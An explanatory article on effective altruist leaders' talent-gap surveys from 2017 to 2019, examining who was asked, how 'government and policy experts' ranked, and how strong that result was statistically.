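# Effective altruist leaders' talent-gap surveys and the perceived shortage of AI governance talent, 2017–2019

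## What was a "talent gap", and why did effective altruists survey their leaders about it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find the actions that do the most good per unit of money or time, and take them. Between 2017 and 2019, two of its central organisations asked about 35 people a year, most of them staff of EA organisations, which skills the movement most needed. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published the 2017 and 2018 surveys. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that 80,000 Hours was then part of, published the 2019 survey. The surveys took place around the EA Leaders Forum, CEA's annual invitation-only meeting. Each time, "government and policy experts" came first among the needs of the movement as a whole, but well down the list of needs for the respondents' own organisations.

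Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In the early years of effective altruism (EA), it was the career idea that most set the movement apart. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. The case for it rests on the very large number of people who could live in the future. Allan Dafoe (2017), a political scientist then at Yale, told an EA conference in Boston that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10,000 trillion lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction has a large expected value. He offered the figures as an aid to thought and asked the audience not to take them too seriously.

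Many longtermists count advanced artificial intelligence among the main threats to that future. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) separated misalignment risks (whether AI systems will reliably do what people want) from strategic risks (how governments, companies and other powerful actors will respond as such systems arrive). AI governance deals mostly with strategic risks. It is work, including research, on the laws, policies, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. In 2017 people in the movement more often called it "AI strategy" or "AI policy".

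### People against money

Effective altruism began by asking how donors could do the most good. GiveWell, its best-known charity evaluator, looked for charities that could use more donations, and several other groups worked to persuade people to pledge part of their income. In 2015, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, argued that the movement had found funding gaps everywhere because it had looked for them. If the founders had asked which job was best for a talented young person, they might have arrived at a different list of causes.

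The article has a definition at its centre, and it concerns one skill at a time. A cause is talent constrained with respect to some skill X when one more paid worker with that skill would bring much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. With P for progress on the cause:

$$\Delta P(\text{one more paid worker with } X) \gg \Delta P(\text{extra funding equal to that worker's salary})$$

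A "talent gap" was the name for a shortage of this kind. A cause can be short of people and money at once, or so intractable that neither helps. People soon applied the term to single organisations as well: an organisation is talent constrained if a typical suitable hire would contribute more by working there than by donating to it. (80,000 Hours later dropped the general term in favour of "skill bottleneck", meaning a specific skill whose scarcity most limits progress on a problem, because readers had misunderstood it.)

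An organisation with money but no applicants could raise its salaries, as an economist would point out. 80,000 Hours accepted that some exchange rate between money and people always exists, but thought it was poor in these causes, where a funder might have to pay unusually high wages or wait years while people trained. A footnote added a more speculative reason, the principal–agent problem. If a donor pays ordinary computer scientists who do not care about the dangers of AI to research those dangers, the donor can hardly tell from day to day whether the work is any good. The donor therefore wants people who share the goal, and once those run out, more money buys little.

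When 80,000 Hours listed the skills that EA organisations lacked, it told readers to add "with an effective altruist mindset" to every item. Under this definition of "talent", a shortage of policy experts meant a shortage of those who shared the movement's aims, even though Washington has plenty of policy experts who don't.

80,000 Hours also expected much more money to become available. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year in 2015 but might eventually give away $8 billion. 80,000 Hours estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to spend well over $400 million a year to draw down that sum, since a 5% return would bring in $400 million a year. It expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years, as young high earners advanced in their careers. It saw nothing that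 would multiply the number of people able to put the money to use.

80,000 Hours gave AI safety research as one example of a talent gap. Elon Musk had just given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Other wealthy funders were interested, 80,000 Hours wrote, but doubted that there were enough capable researchers. The main exception was campaigning against factory farming, where charities had keen volunteers but no money to hire them.

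Much of the dispute was about which organisation to treat as typical. A post on the movement's online forum had argued that 50–80% of its members should earn to give in the long run. Its example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which a couple of people could run and which could absorb millions. 80,000 Hours replied that GiveWell had picked that charity precisely because it lacked money, and that using GiveWell itself as the model, or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied risks to humanity's survival, would reverse the ratio of people earning to give to people working directly. The reply is fair, but a sample of organisations that struggle to hire is also selective, and will show that people are scarce.

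80,000 Hours also granted that funding gaps have advantages. Anyone can help fill one, because one person's dollar is as good as another's, whereas only a few people can fill any given talent gap. Donors can give 30% of their income, but few jobs can be done in 30% of a working week. It is also easier to collect strong evidence for the effect of a shipment of bed nets than for the effect of a new hire. The first point leads fairly directly to the surveys, because if the movement's members should be doing different jobs from one another, somebody has to find out which jobs.

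The 2015 article already contained the method of asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two of the four named figures in the millions. Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had also asked 15 leaders of EA organisations about their most pressing needs. From that poll and a separate series of interviews, 80,000 Hours gave its impression of the recurring needs, without counts. These included people with in-depth knowledge of the policy world, as well as AI safety researchers, managers and operations staff.

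The argument applied well to policy. A philanthropist cannot easily improve relations between America and China by donating money, but a young person can join the foreign service and build expertise there. Open Philanthropy had said it would like to fund a science policy think tank. According to 80,000 Hours, the project could have started the following week if the movement had had members with the right knowledge and the ability to lead it.

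### The survey of August 2016

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours put the questions more systematically to 16 organisations, including GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, FHI and 80,000 Hours itself. It gave them a list of six kinds of role and asked which they were looking to fill. It published the answers in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). Ten organisations wanted generalist researchers, seven wanted web developers, seven wanted managers, six wanted operations staff, five wanted marketing staff and five wanted administrative staff.

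Policy was not one of the six options, but respondents raised it in the free-text answers, where 80,000 Hours counted two mentions of policy experts, compared with three each for economists and scientists. A separate open question asked what types of talent EA as a whole needed more of, and three of the twelve published replies name policy. One respondent called it the biggest gap of the past year, "both in terms of knowing about it, and actually doing it". Two more wrote about governance or politics. In one way these answers are better evidence than ticked boxes, because the form had not suggested policy to respondents. But they cannot show how policy ranked against other needs (four of the same twelve replies mention management), and none of them links policy to AI.

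Organisations were also asked how large a donation would leave them indifferent between having the last person they had hired and having the money. The twelve answers had an average of $505,000 and a median of $307,000, with a few very large figures raising the average. Based on these results, 80,000 Hours advised its readers that someone as skilled as these recent hires would do better to earn to give if they could donate more than about $500,000 over the few years they would otherwise spend in the job.

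In March 2017, 80,000 Hours had to loosen the rule because the question had not made clear whether the donation was a single payment or an annual one. If respondents had meant a single payment for the hire's entire stay, the value per year was much lower, so it divided the figures by four, its estimate of how many years someone in their late twenties typically stays in a job. This turned the average into a range of $126,000 to $505,000 and the median into a range of $77,000 to $307,000. The wording alone had created a fourfold uncertainty, which is a lot for a number meant to guide a choice between two careers.

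The organisations also rated themselves from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding). The average was 2.1, or 1.6 when 80,000 Hours gave larger organisations more weight. Yet their managers spent more of their time on fundraising (12% on average) than on hiring (9%). 80,000 Hours noticed this tension and suggested that the organisations might believe the right candidates did not exist, might be neglecting recruitment, or might be putting their effort into keeping the staff they had. The survey data were not enough to show which explanation was right.

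### AI governance in 2017

Very few people then worked on governing advanced AI. The largest group was at FHI, where "almost a dozen of us" were working on the problem, Dafoe said in a 2017 conversation published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a budget count by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts, found that FHI had the only large centre for AI strategy. The others were the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a few tiny groups, such as Dafoe's at Yale, that mostly paid little or nothing. Spending on AI safety of all kinds doubled in 2016 to about $6.6 million, while strategy budgets grew by about 20%. Farquhar left out near-term AI policy, such as rules for driverless cars, which occupied more people. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage estimated that less than 10%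 of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems. Jobs were also rare. In *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Wiblin said he often met very able people who wanted to enter the field but found few groups that were hiring. In a profile of the AI problem from the same year, he estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on making AI safe. These figures suggest that the governance of advanced AI employed no more than a few dozen people. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), since marked as no longer endorsed, Carrick Flynn wrote of a "currently tiny field" whose institutions could not yet absorb most of the talented people who wanted to join.

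### What the later surveys were for

80,000 Hours replaced its first survey with a longer one in August 2017, and carried out most of it at that year's Leaders Forum in Oakland, California. It added "government and policy experts" to the list of skills. Respondents now chose from the list twice, once for what their own organisation would need (the own-organisation question) and once for what EA as a whole would need (the community-wide question). The question about the value of a hire now specified a three-year period and covered junior and senior staff separately.

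80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) was written for readers choosing a career, and begins by asking where in the movement a person could have the highest impact at that moment. Leaders of effective altruist organisations reported how much money they would forgo to keep a recent hire. If a reader thinks these organisations are among the best places to donate, that sum measures the hire's work in donations to top charities, and the reader can compare it with what they could give away from a well-paid job. From these figures, 80,000 Hours concluded that many staff were doing far more good than they could by earning to give. It told readers who were unsure whether they would suit such a job that there was "huge value" in finding out.

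That advice came with conditions. The high values applied to people who were an excellent fit for the role, and more to senior posts than to junior ones. They were also for staff the organisation had already vetted and partly trained, so a newcomer would be worth less.

The ranking of skills helped readers who were further from a job decide which skills to learn. 80,000 Hours highlighted the growing demand for specialists, including policy experts. Such advice is useful only if the demand lasts until readers finish their training. Web development had tied for second place in 2016, but a year later it was among the skills that leaders mentioned least, and 80,000 Hours warned that demand for it could return just as quickly.

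## Who was asked, and whose views were missing?

The surveys had 38 respondents in 2017, 37 in 2018 and 33 in 2019. For the first two, 80,000 Hours collected most of the answers at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, in August 2017 and June 2018, and emailed other people to fill the gaps. In 2019, CEA and 80,000 Hours compiled the questions and sent them to 56 people CEA had invited to the forum. Nearly all the answers came in before the meeting began, around 1 July, and some came from people who never attended.

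The response rate fell each year. In 2017 it was 86%, with six people not answering. Where necessary, 80,000 Hours replaced them with the next most senior person at the same organisation. In 2018, 18 people did not answer and the rate was about two-thirds, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In 2019 it was 59%. Respondents also skipped questions. One question in 2017 drew only 15 answers, and the average question in 2018 drew 25.

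Four organisations supplied between 30% and 48% of the respondents:

| Respondents' employer | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 80,000 Hours | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CEA | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 24 | 26 | 17 |
| Total | 38 | 37 | 33 |

The four had close ties. 80,000 Hours and CEA ran the surveys and also supplied five or six of the respondents each time. 80,000 Hours reported in 2017 that Open Philanthropy had recently begun to fund the charities that build the movement, in some cases covering up to half of their budgets. People who share a funder and often an office are likely to share opinions too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

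Most of the other organisations had one or two respondents. They included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does technical research on AI safety, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities roughly as GiveWell assesses global health charities. GiveWell had two respondents in 2017, one in 2018 and none on the 2019 list. The AI company DeepMind had one each year, and OpenAI had one in 2018. The 2017 DeepMind respondent was included only because they had just left a job at another of the organisations. That year's sample also included two major donors and three researchers with no post at an EA organisation. The term "leaders" was used loosely, and CEA noted in 2019 that an organisation's presence on the list did not mean its head had responded.

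### How the organisers chose people

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours aimed to include at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and whose founders strongly identified with effective altruism, and it thought it had largely succeeded. Robert Wiblin, who chose the 2017 sample, explained the rule more fully in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the results. An organisation qualified if it had been a founding part of the movement, if its founders identified strongly with the movement, or if most of its current leaders identified with effective altruism more than with any other community.

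The rule for inclusion was imprecise. In 2017 Wiblin did not think that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, met it. A year later the survey had a respondent from the centre, but the Against Malaria Foundation and the animal charity Mercy for Animals were still not included.

The sample for 2019 was CEA's guest list for the forum. Amy Labenz, who organised the forum, drew up a long list of names with suggestions from outside advisers. She, her colleague Julia Wise and Max Dalton, then CEA's interim director, voted yes, no or maybe on each name, and Labenz made the final choice. The initial list had 58 people. The first forum, in 2016, was larger, with about 100 invitations and 62 attendees, but CEA had since narrowed the forum's purpose.

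CEA wanted people who were trying to shape the movement's overall direction, whatever cause they worked on. Aaron Gertler, who wrote up the 2019 results, illustrated this with the Against Malaria Foundation. He considered it an important charity, but knew of nobody on its staff who had both a strong interest in the movement and experience building it, and he doubted that its chief executive would get much out of most of the sessions.

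Choosing guests this way is sensible for a meeting but harder to defend for a survey, because nobody had chosen them for their knowledge of which skills were scarce. CEA also left out some earlier participants in 2019. It did not invite Rethink Charity, which had supplied one respondent in 2017 and two in 2018, or anyone from the discussion site LessWrong. Any change in the answers between 2018 and 2019 could therefore reflect a change of guests.

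### Who was absent

The published lists of employers included no government bodies or mainstream policy think tanks. A few respondents each year were listed without an employer, including five under "other" in 2018, so a government employee could be among them. Global health was also thinly represented. The main 2018 sample included nobody from the charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommended.

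The absence of policy employers matters a good deal for the surveys' best-known result. Most policy experts work for governments and established think tanks, nearly all of which are older than effective altruism. A rule based on who founded an organisation will therefore exclude almost all of these employers. Respondents' answers about their own organisations' future needs thus described hiring at research institutes, grant-makers and small charities. When they said that EA as a whole needed government and policy experts, most were judging a labour market in which they did not recruit.

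After the 2018 survey, a reader suggested that 80,000 Hours ask people in its priority areas about their needs, whether or not their leaders came from the movement. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the survey directly covered only about six of its ten priority paths (the careers it ranked highest for expected impact) and agreed to consider surveying people outside the movement. The survey had also asked respondents to put a price on recruits to several careers, partly because the employers concerned could not answer for themselves. One of these careers was an AI-related job as a senior security staffer in the US government, so eighteen people, mostly from EA organisations, were in effect valuing a hire on the government's behalf.

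AI governance had somewhat better coverage than government itself. FHI, which had the largest group working on it, supplied two to four respondents a year. But the published lists do not identify individuals or their teams, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those respondents worked on governance.

### The dispute over representativeness

Jacy Reese of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people extend moral concern to other beings, took the 2017 survey and later objected to how 80,000 Hours presented it. Reese sorted the 31 respondents with a listed employer by the cause their organisation served. Fourteen worked at "meta" organisations, which build the movement or compare causes, and 12.5 at organisations concerned with the far future. Only 3 worked on poverty and 1.5 on animals. The halves come from splitting one respondent between two causes. Reese argued that, given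 this sample, it was unsurprising that meta and far-future work ranked highest, and that 80,000 Hours should not have called it a general survey of EA leaders.

Reese also criticised the selection rule, which was based on who had founded an organisation. Work on the far future is a young field, so members of the movement founded many of the field's organisations, whereas most poverty and animal charities predate the movement. The rule therefore favoured far-future work, and Reese noted that this bias happened to match 80,000 Hours' own priorities. The rule also seemed to have been applied unevenly. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, was missing even though it had been founded explicitly on EA principles.

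Wiblin replied that any definition leaves borderline cases, and that the article listed the organisations near the top so that readers could see whose views they were getting. He thought the worst fault was that GiveWell, a central organisation with a huge budget, had too little weight, because its staff had contributed only one vote on which cause was best. People who specialised in one cause had also tended to leave that question blank. He hoped to enlarge the sample.

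The reply did not satisfy Reese, who thought most readers would never work through the qualifications. Reese suggested asking leaders to weigh individual arguments instead of conclusions. If two leaders prioritize the far future because of the same calculation of how many people might live then, a poll of conclusions counts one argument twice. Answers about skills would have the same problem if respondents had picked up their view of the policy gap from one another.

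80,000 Hours was discussing the problem at length by 2018. It classed ten of its respondents as working on the long-term future, eight on meta-research, seven on movement building, four on animal welfare, two on poverty and five on other things. It pointed out that leaders' beliefs could cause such a tilt as well as result from it, since people who change their minds about the top priority tend to change jobs. But it also listed less flattering explanations. Leaders might follow intellectual fashion, enjoy holding counterintuitive views, or hire people who already agreed with them.

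In 2019 the criticism came from several readers of CEA's write-up. One estimated that about half the respondents were in London and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that most of the organisations focused on longtermism or on risks to humanity's survival, especially from AI. The published list does show a geographical concentration, and it fits these figures if one leaves out the six respondents without a named employer and counts Oxford and Cambridge as London, though "southern England" would have been more accurate. CEA had warned that the results did not represent everyone in EA, or even every leader, but the critic thought this wording still suggested a more or less random selection of leaders.

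Gertler answered that the respondents were a narrower group than the invitees. The critic had named seven missing organisations, and three of them had people on the invitation list. He thought the sample would have looked more diverse if everyone had replied.

Another reader asked whether particular organisations had been invited, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new AI policy think tank in Washington. CEA declined to say, because one of the organisations had asked it not to and answering for the others would have revealed which one. It did disclose that several of them had "representatives" (staff, board members or advisers) who either had not filled in the survey or were listed under another employer. The reader called this an unsatisfying halfway point between a private meeting and a public one. A MIRI employee defended the arrangement, saying that people in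 influential positions may have good reasons to keep some distance from the EA label. Even if so, the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether anyone from the think tank was invited, though it was one of the few organisations in the discussion that hired policy experts for AI work.

Dalton conceded more than his colleagues had. He wrote that CEA had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways", that the networks of the three people who voted had probably biased the invitation list, and that the title "EA Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake. He suggested that readers think of the guests as people CEA found it useful to bring together, and change their own views less than the headline implied.

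The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later acknowledged this in *Mistakes we've made*, a page last updated in 2024. It wrote that it had increasingly invited people from organisations focused on longtermism or global catastrophic risks, and that it should have stopped using the event's name once the guests no longer represented the community's leaders. CEA had already renamed the event the Coordination Forum in 2020. It has been called the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Meta Coordination Forum*.

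### What the robustness checks covered

80,000 Hours tested whether the make-up of the sample affected its results. In 2017 it weighted answers by the budget of the respondent's organisation, so two respondents from an organisation with 20% of the combined budget each got a weight of 10%. Respondents had estimated how much more good their organisations would do with twice the funding or twice the pool of applicants. Weighting lowered the average for funding from 36% to 28% but barely changed the average for applicants, which rose from 48% to 49%. 80,000 Hours found that weighted and unweighted averages rarely differed much, and dropped the weighting in 2018 because it had taken so much time.

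80,000 Hours used the weights only for averages on questions about organisations, so they did not affect the ranking of skills. The published skills table was a count of how many people had ticked each box.

In 2018 it tried a different test, giving each organisation a single vote split among its respondents. It reported that this "did not substantially change any of our conclusions". This statement appears in a discussion of how respondents ranked four charitable funds, for the long-term future, the EA community, animal welfare and global development. It did not include a recalculated skills table with the statement.

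In its most ambitious check, 80,000 Hours wrote to 20 people outside the main sample who worked at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended, and who had considered themselves effective altruists before they took the job. Thirteen replied, including three from the Humane League and two from GiveWell. Eleven of them ranked all four funds. At the median, they rated the animal fund a third more cost-effective than the long-term future and community funds, which tied, and rated the global development fund well below those. When 80,000 Hours pooled these answers with the main sample, the long-term future fund's rating fell from 1.67 times as cost-effective as the community fund to equal with it. Both funds still rated far above the animal and global development funds.

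The order of the causes stayed mostly the same, though there was less enthusiasm for the top-ranked ones. This only modestly supports 80,000 Hours' conclusion, because the new respondents had also been screened for loyalty to the movement.

In Appendix 3 of the 2018 report, nine members of this group rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 3.6 on average and their shortage of funding at 2.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are close to the main sample's after adjusting for the 0–4 scale used there. Six members valued keeping a senior colleague for three years at a median of $275,000, against $3 million in the main sample, so the choice of respondents could evidently change an answer more than tenfold.

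The appendix has no table of the skills these people thought scarce. Their written comments on what was lacking mention management, operations and social skills. One of them mentioned policy when proposing a new fund, but meant policy in low- and middle-income countries, not AI governance.

80,000 Hours published robustness checks for the ranking of causes and for some of the questions about money and hiring, but not for the ranking of skills. A check was needed there too, because policy experts led the community-wide list by only two votes in both 2017 and 2018, and a slightly different set of guests could have put another skill first.

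### Did the leaders speak for the movement's core?

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours offered a broader defence in May 2020. Critics had often contrasted the leaders' views with the EA Survey, a questionnaire open to anyone in the movement, in which global poverty was the most popular cause. The 2019 edition asked people to rate their engagement from 1 to 5. About 450 of the 2,100 who answered chose 5, a level that might involve working at an EA organisation or helping to lead a local group. Todd guessed that about 40% of such people had taken the survey, which implied a total of around 1,000.

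Todd compared the top causes of the most engaged survey respondents with how the 2019 forum respondents would have divided the movement's resources. On average, the forum respondents gave 54% to longtermist causes, 20% to meta work and 24% to near-term causes such as global health. Among the most engaged survey respondents, 48% chose a longtermist cause as the top priority, 28% meta work and 24% a near-term cause. Including people who rated their engagement 4 lowered the longtermist share to 43%. Priorities differed sharply only among those who chose 3, who favored global poverty and climate change. Todd concluded that the real divide was between the committed core and newer or less involved members, and that the leaders reflected the core fairly well.

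Todd acknowledged that the two questions differed, since one was about the ideal split of resources and the other about a single top cause. He also saw a risk of circularity, because people who reject longtermism may find it harder to get the jobs and conference places that count as engagement. He therefore also looked at users of the movement's online forum and found a similar pattern.

One reader suggested that the movement's core might agree with its leaders because people unconvinced by longtermism had drifted away or stopped calling themselves engaged. Todd accepted that this could be part of the explanation. Another commenter knew far more people who had converted to longtermism than had left over the movement's focus on it. David Moss, who had helped with the data, added that forum users' views had moved only slightly towards longtermism since 2017 and that many people had switched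 into longtermist causes, but he could not rule out that many others had left earlier.

Even if Todd was right, his comparison was about causes, not skills. It suggests that the forum respondents were more likely to have ranked skills with the same goals in mind as other committed members. This is of some use, because people who put AI near the top will tend to look for the skills that AI work needs. But whether policy experts were scarce depends on particular jobs and the people available to fill them, and committed effective altruists could share their leaders' priorities without knowing any more than those leaders about hiring in Washington.

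## How high did government and policy expertise rank each year?

In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked respondents two questions about skills. One was which kinds of talent their own organisation would "need more of" in the coming five years, and the other was which kinds "EA as a whole" would need more of in that time. For each question, respondents could pick up to six answers from a list of 23. CEA asked the same questions in 2019, with trivial changes of wording. The 2017 list had 19 options, and 80,000 Hours only paraphrased that year's questions in its article.

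In 2018 and 2019, a pick showed only that a respondent put a skill among their top six. A skill that everybody considered the sixth most urgent need would have ranked above one that half of them considered vital. "Need more of" is also ambiguous, because a need can be large without growing. A reader of the 2019 results suggested asking people to rate skills from 0 to 10 instead, and specifying whether the question was about the size of the need or its growth. The reader pointed out that management might always score 10 and government expertise 7, yet both would make the top six.

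The phrase "EA as a whole" was also ambiguous. After the 2018 survey, a reader asked whether it covered high-impact jobs anywhere in the world or mostly jobs at EA organisations. 80,000 Hours replied that it meant the world as a whole, and that respondents seemed to have understood this because they ranked policy experts first. That is plausible, but it infers how respondents read the question from the answers they gave.

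### The counts

80,000 Hours published full tables for 2017 and 2018. For 2019, Rethink Charity (2019), the organisation behind the EA Survey, reported the leading answers as percentages of all selections. For EA as a whole, these were government and policy (12.9%) and management (12.3%). For respondents' own organisations, they were generalist researchers (9.4%), operations (8.9%) and management (7.8%).

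These percentages are enough to work out the 2019 counts. CEA counted 351 selections across the two questions, and 33 people picking up to six answers could make at most 198 selections on either one. The only split that fits this limit and reproduces all five percentages is 171 selections for EA as a whole and 180 for respondents' own organisations. For EA as a whole, policy therefore had 22 selections (12.9% of 171) and management had 21 (12.3%).

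The remaining 2019 places in this table come from *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, in which the blogger agent18 listed the top seven answers to each question in each year. The 2019 counts are reconstructed.

| Question and place | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA as a whole, 1st | Government and policy (23) | Government and policy (23) | Government and policy (about 22) |
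| EA as a whole, 2nd | Good judgement and wide knowledge (21) | Operations (21) | Management (about 21) |
| EA as a whole, 3rd | Management (18) | Machine learning / AI (19) | Setting priorities |
| EA as a whole, 4th | Machine learning / AI; movement building (14 each) | Management (17) | Founding organisations |
| Own organisation, 1st | Good judgement and wide knowledge; generalist researchers (20 each) | Operations; management (20 each) | Generalist researchers (about 17) |
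| Own organisation, next | Management (15) | Generalist researchers (19) | Operations (about 16) |
| Own organisation, next | Operations; administrators; mathematics and statistics (10 each) | Machine learning / AI (11) | Management (about 14) |
| Government and policy, own organisation | 6 (14th of 19) | 7 (joint 10th of 23) | Not in the top seven |

The number of respondents who chose policy for EA as a whole barely changed, but respondents selected more answers each year. They made 150 selections in 2017, or about 3.9 each, and the average rose to 4.8 in 2018 and about 5.2 in 2019. Policy therefore fell from 15.3% of all selections in 2017 to 12.9% in both later years, even though the share of respondents choosing it rose from 61% to 62% to about 67%, assuming that everyone who returned the form answered the question. There were too few respondents for either change to establish a trend.

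The list of options also changed. In 2017 the runner-up was a single broad option that combined good calibration (knowing how confident to be), wide knowledge and judging what is important. The 2018 list had three narrower options for similar skills: setting the right priorities (15 selections), forecasting (6) and broad general knowledge (3). Together they had 24 selections, one more than policy. Some people may have picked more than one of them, so a combined option might have finished behind policy again, but it might also have ranked first. "Government and policy experts" remained one option throughout, although it covered everything from AI to public health.

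### Two columns and their sum

Respondents picked most skills about equally often on the two questions. In 2018, for example, 20 people said their own organisation would need more operations staff and 21 said EA as a whole would. The main exception was policy, whose two counts differed by 17 in 2017 and by 16 in 2018, about twice the largest difference for any other skill in either year.

Respondents wanted more policy experts for the movement as a whole, but few wanted them for their own organisations. Several other skills showed the opposite pattern. In 2017, eight people wanted their own organisation to have more staff who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, but nobody picked this for the movement. Ten wanted more mathematicians or statisticians for their own organisations, but only one thought the movement needed them.

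80,000 Hours also added the two columns together and, in 2017, ranked the most needed skills by their sum in its key figures. This moves policy well down the order:

| Skill | 2017 sum | 2018 sum |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement and wide knowledge | 41 | Not offered as one option |
| Operations | 23 | 41 |
| Management | 33 | 37 |
| Generalist researchers | 33 | 33 |
| Government and policy experts | 29 | 30 |
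| Machine learning / AI expertise | 23 | 30 |

Policy ranked fourth in 2017 and tied for fourth with machine learning in 2018. In 2019 management's sum was about 35, which almost certainly put it ahead of policy again. In line with the 2017 ranking, 80,000 Hours described researchers and managers as the roles most in demand that year, and mentioned policy separately as one of several specialist subjects with rising demand. Its 2018 summary listed the top answers to each question separately.

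The sum of the two columns is hard to interpret. The surveyed organisations are already part of EA as a whole, so adding the columns gives their needs extra weight and mixes the answers to two different questions. The own-organisation column, where policy was a minor need, is more useful to someone hoping to work at one of those organisations, while the community-wide column is more useful to someone willing to work anywhere.

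Rethink Charity's survey of the wider movement asked people in which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 118 (9.8%) had it in government and policy, compared with 214 (17.7%) in management and 131 (10.9%) in operations. Rethink Charity cautiously concluded that members had less policy experience than the leaders' ranking would suggest. Caution was necessary because the leaders had said which skills mattered, but not how many people the movement needed with each.

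Rethink Charity then compared people who had worked at an EA organisation with people who had applied to or planned to work at one but had not yet done so. Policy experience appeared to be more common in the second group. It wrote that there seemed to be an oversupply of candidates with policy experience, if the skills of existing staff are a guide to what these organisations need. They are at best a rough guide, since an organisation may lack a skill because it has failed to hire for it. But few respondents said their own organisation needed policy experts, so the two surveys' results are consistent on this point. EA organisations could have too many applicants with policy experience while government has too few people with it.

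### How secure was first place?

Policy led by two selections in 2017, two in 2018 and about one in 2019. A statistical test of such a lead has to allow for the fact that the same people chose among all the skills. In 2018, anyone who picked both policy and operations, or neither, tells us nothing about which was more popular. Let $b$ be the number who picked policy but not operations, and $c$ the number who picked operations but not policy. The published totals fix only the difference:

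$$b - c = 23 - 21 = 2$$

If the two skills were equally popular, each of these $b + c$ people would be like the toss of a fair coin. The best case for policy is that only two people distinguished between the skills and both preferred policy. Even then, the probability of so one-sided a result, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5$$

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. For a given lead, the evidence gets weaker as more respondents choose only one of the two skills. With 37 respondents, the largest possible split is 16 against 14, which gives a p-value of about 0.86. The 2017 lead is weak evidence for the same reason, and the 2019 lead of one selection is no evidence of a difference.

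Policy's four-person lead over machine learning in 2018 was also too small to show that it ranked higher, since the lowest possible p-value for a lead of that size is 0.125. The counts do support placing policy in a leading group. In 2018, 23 people picked policy for EA as a whole and nobody picked web development or philosophy, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

Policy's first place among the movement's needs depends on a couple of responses, but there is much firmer evidence that respondents saw a greater need for policy experts outside their own organisations than inside them. In 2018, 23 people picked policy for EA as a whole and 7 picked it for their own organisation. If the same people answered both questions, then even in the least favourable case, where none of the seven also picked policy for EA as a whole, the p-value is about 0.005. The equivalent for 2017 is about 0.002.

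### What the margin of error leaves out

If all 37 people answered the community-wide question in 2018, 23 of them, or 62%, picked policy. Treating them as a random sample from a large population of similar people gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 76%, so possibly less than half of that population would have picked policy. Fewer than 37 may have answered. If everyone kept to the limit of six selections, the 178 selections came from at least 30 people, and 23 out of 30 would be 77%.

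80,000 Hours surveyed a small, specific group rather than a random sample of a large population, and most of the group answered. If we want to know what that group thought, the uncertainty comes from the people who did not reply, and we can bound it without sampling theory. In 2018, 80,000 Hours approached 55 people, of whom 18 did not fill in the form. Assuming that all 37 respondents answered the question, policy's share of the whole group was between 42% (23/55, if none of the 18 would have picked it) and 75% (41/55, if all of them would have).

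The same calculation gives a range of 52% to 66% for 2017, when only six people did not reply, and about 39% to 80% for 2019, when 33 of 56 replied. As the response rate fell, the survey provided less information each year about the people CEA and 80,000 Hours had wanted to hear from, even though the headline result stayed the same.

A complete response would have removed this uncertainty, but it would not have corrected any skew in the guest list or made respondents think harder. 80,000 Hours warned in both its reports that many people had answered difficult questions quickly and that the results would often represent "a gut reaction". In 2017, many respondents inverted their answers to one of the trickier questions, giving 1/x instead of x. Ticking skills on a list is easier than that, but predicting what a whole movement will need in five years is still hard, and respondents could tick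 a box without much thought.

### Three similar years

80,000 Hours noted in 2018 that the answers had changed little in twelve months and wrote that this "gives us more confidence" in the 2017 results. It concluded that the needs seemed stable, so building skills in these areas could be valuable in the long run. Stability matters to people about to spend several years training, because a ranking that changed sharply from year to year would be a poor basis for planning a career.

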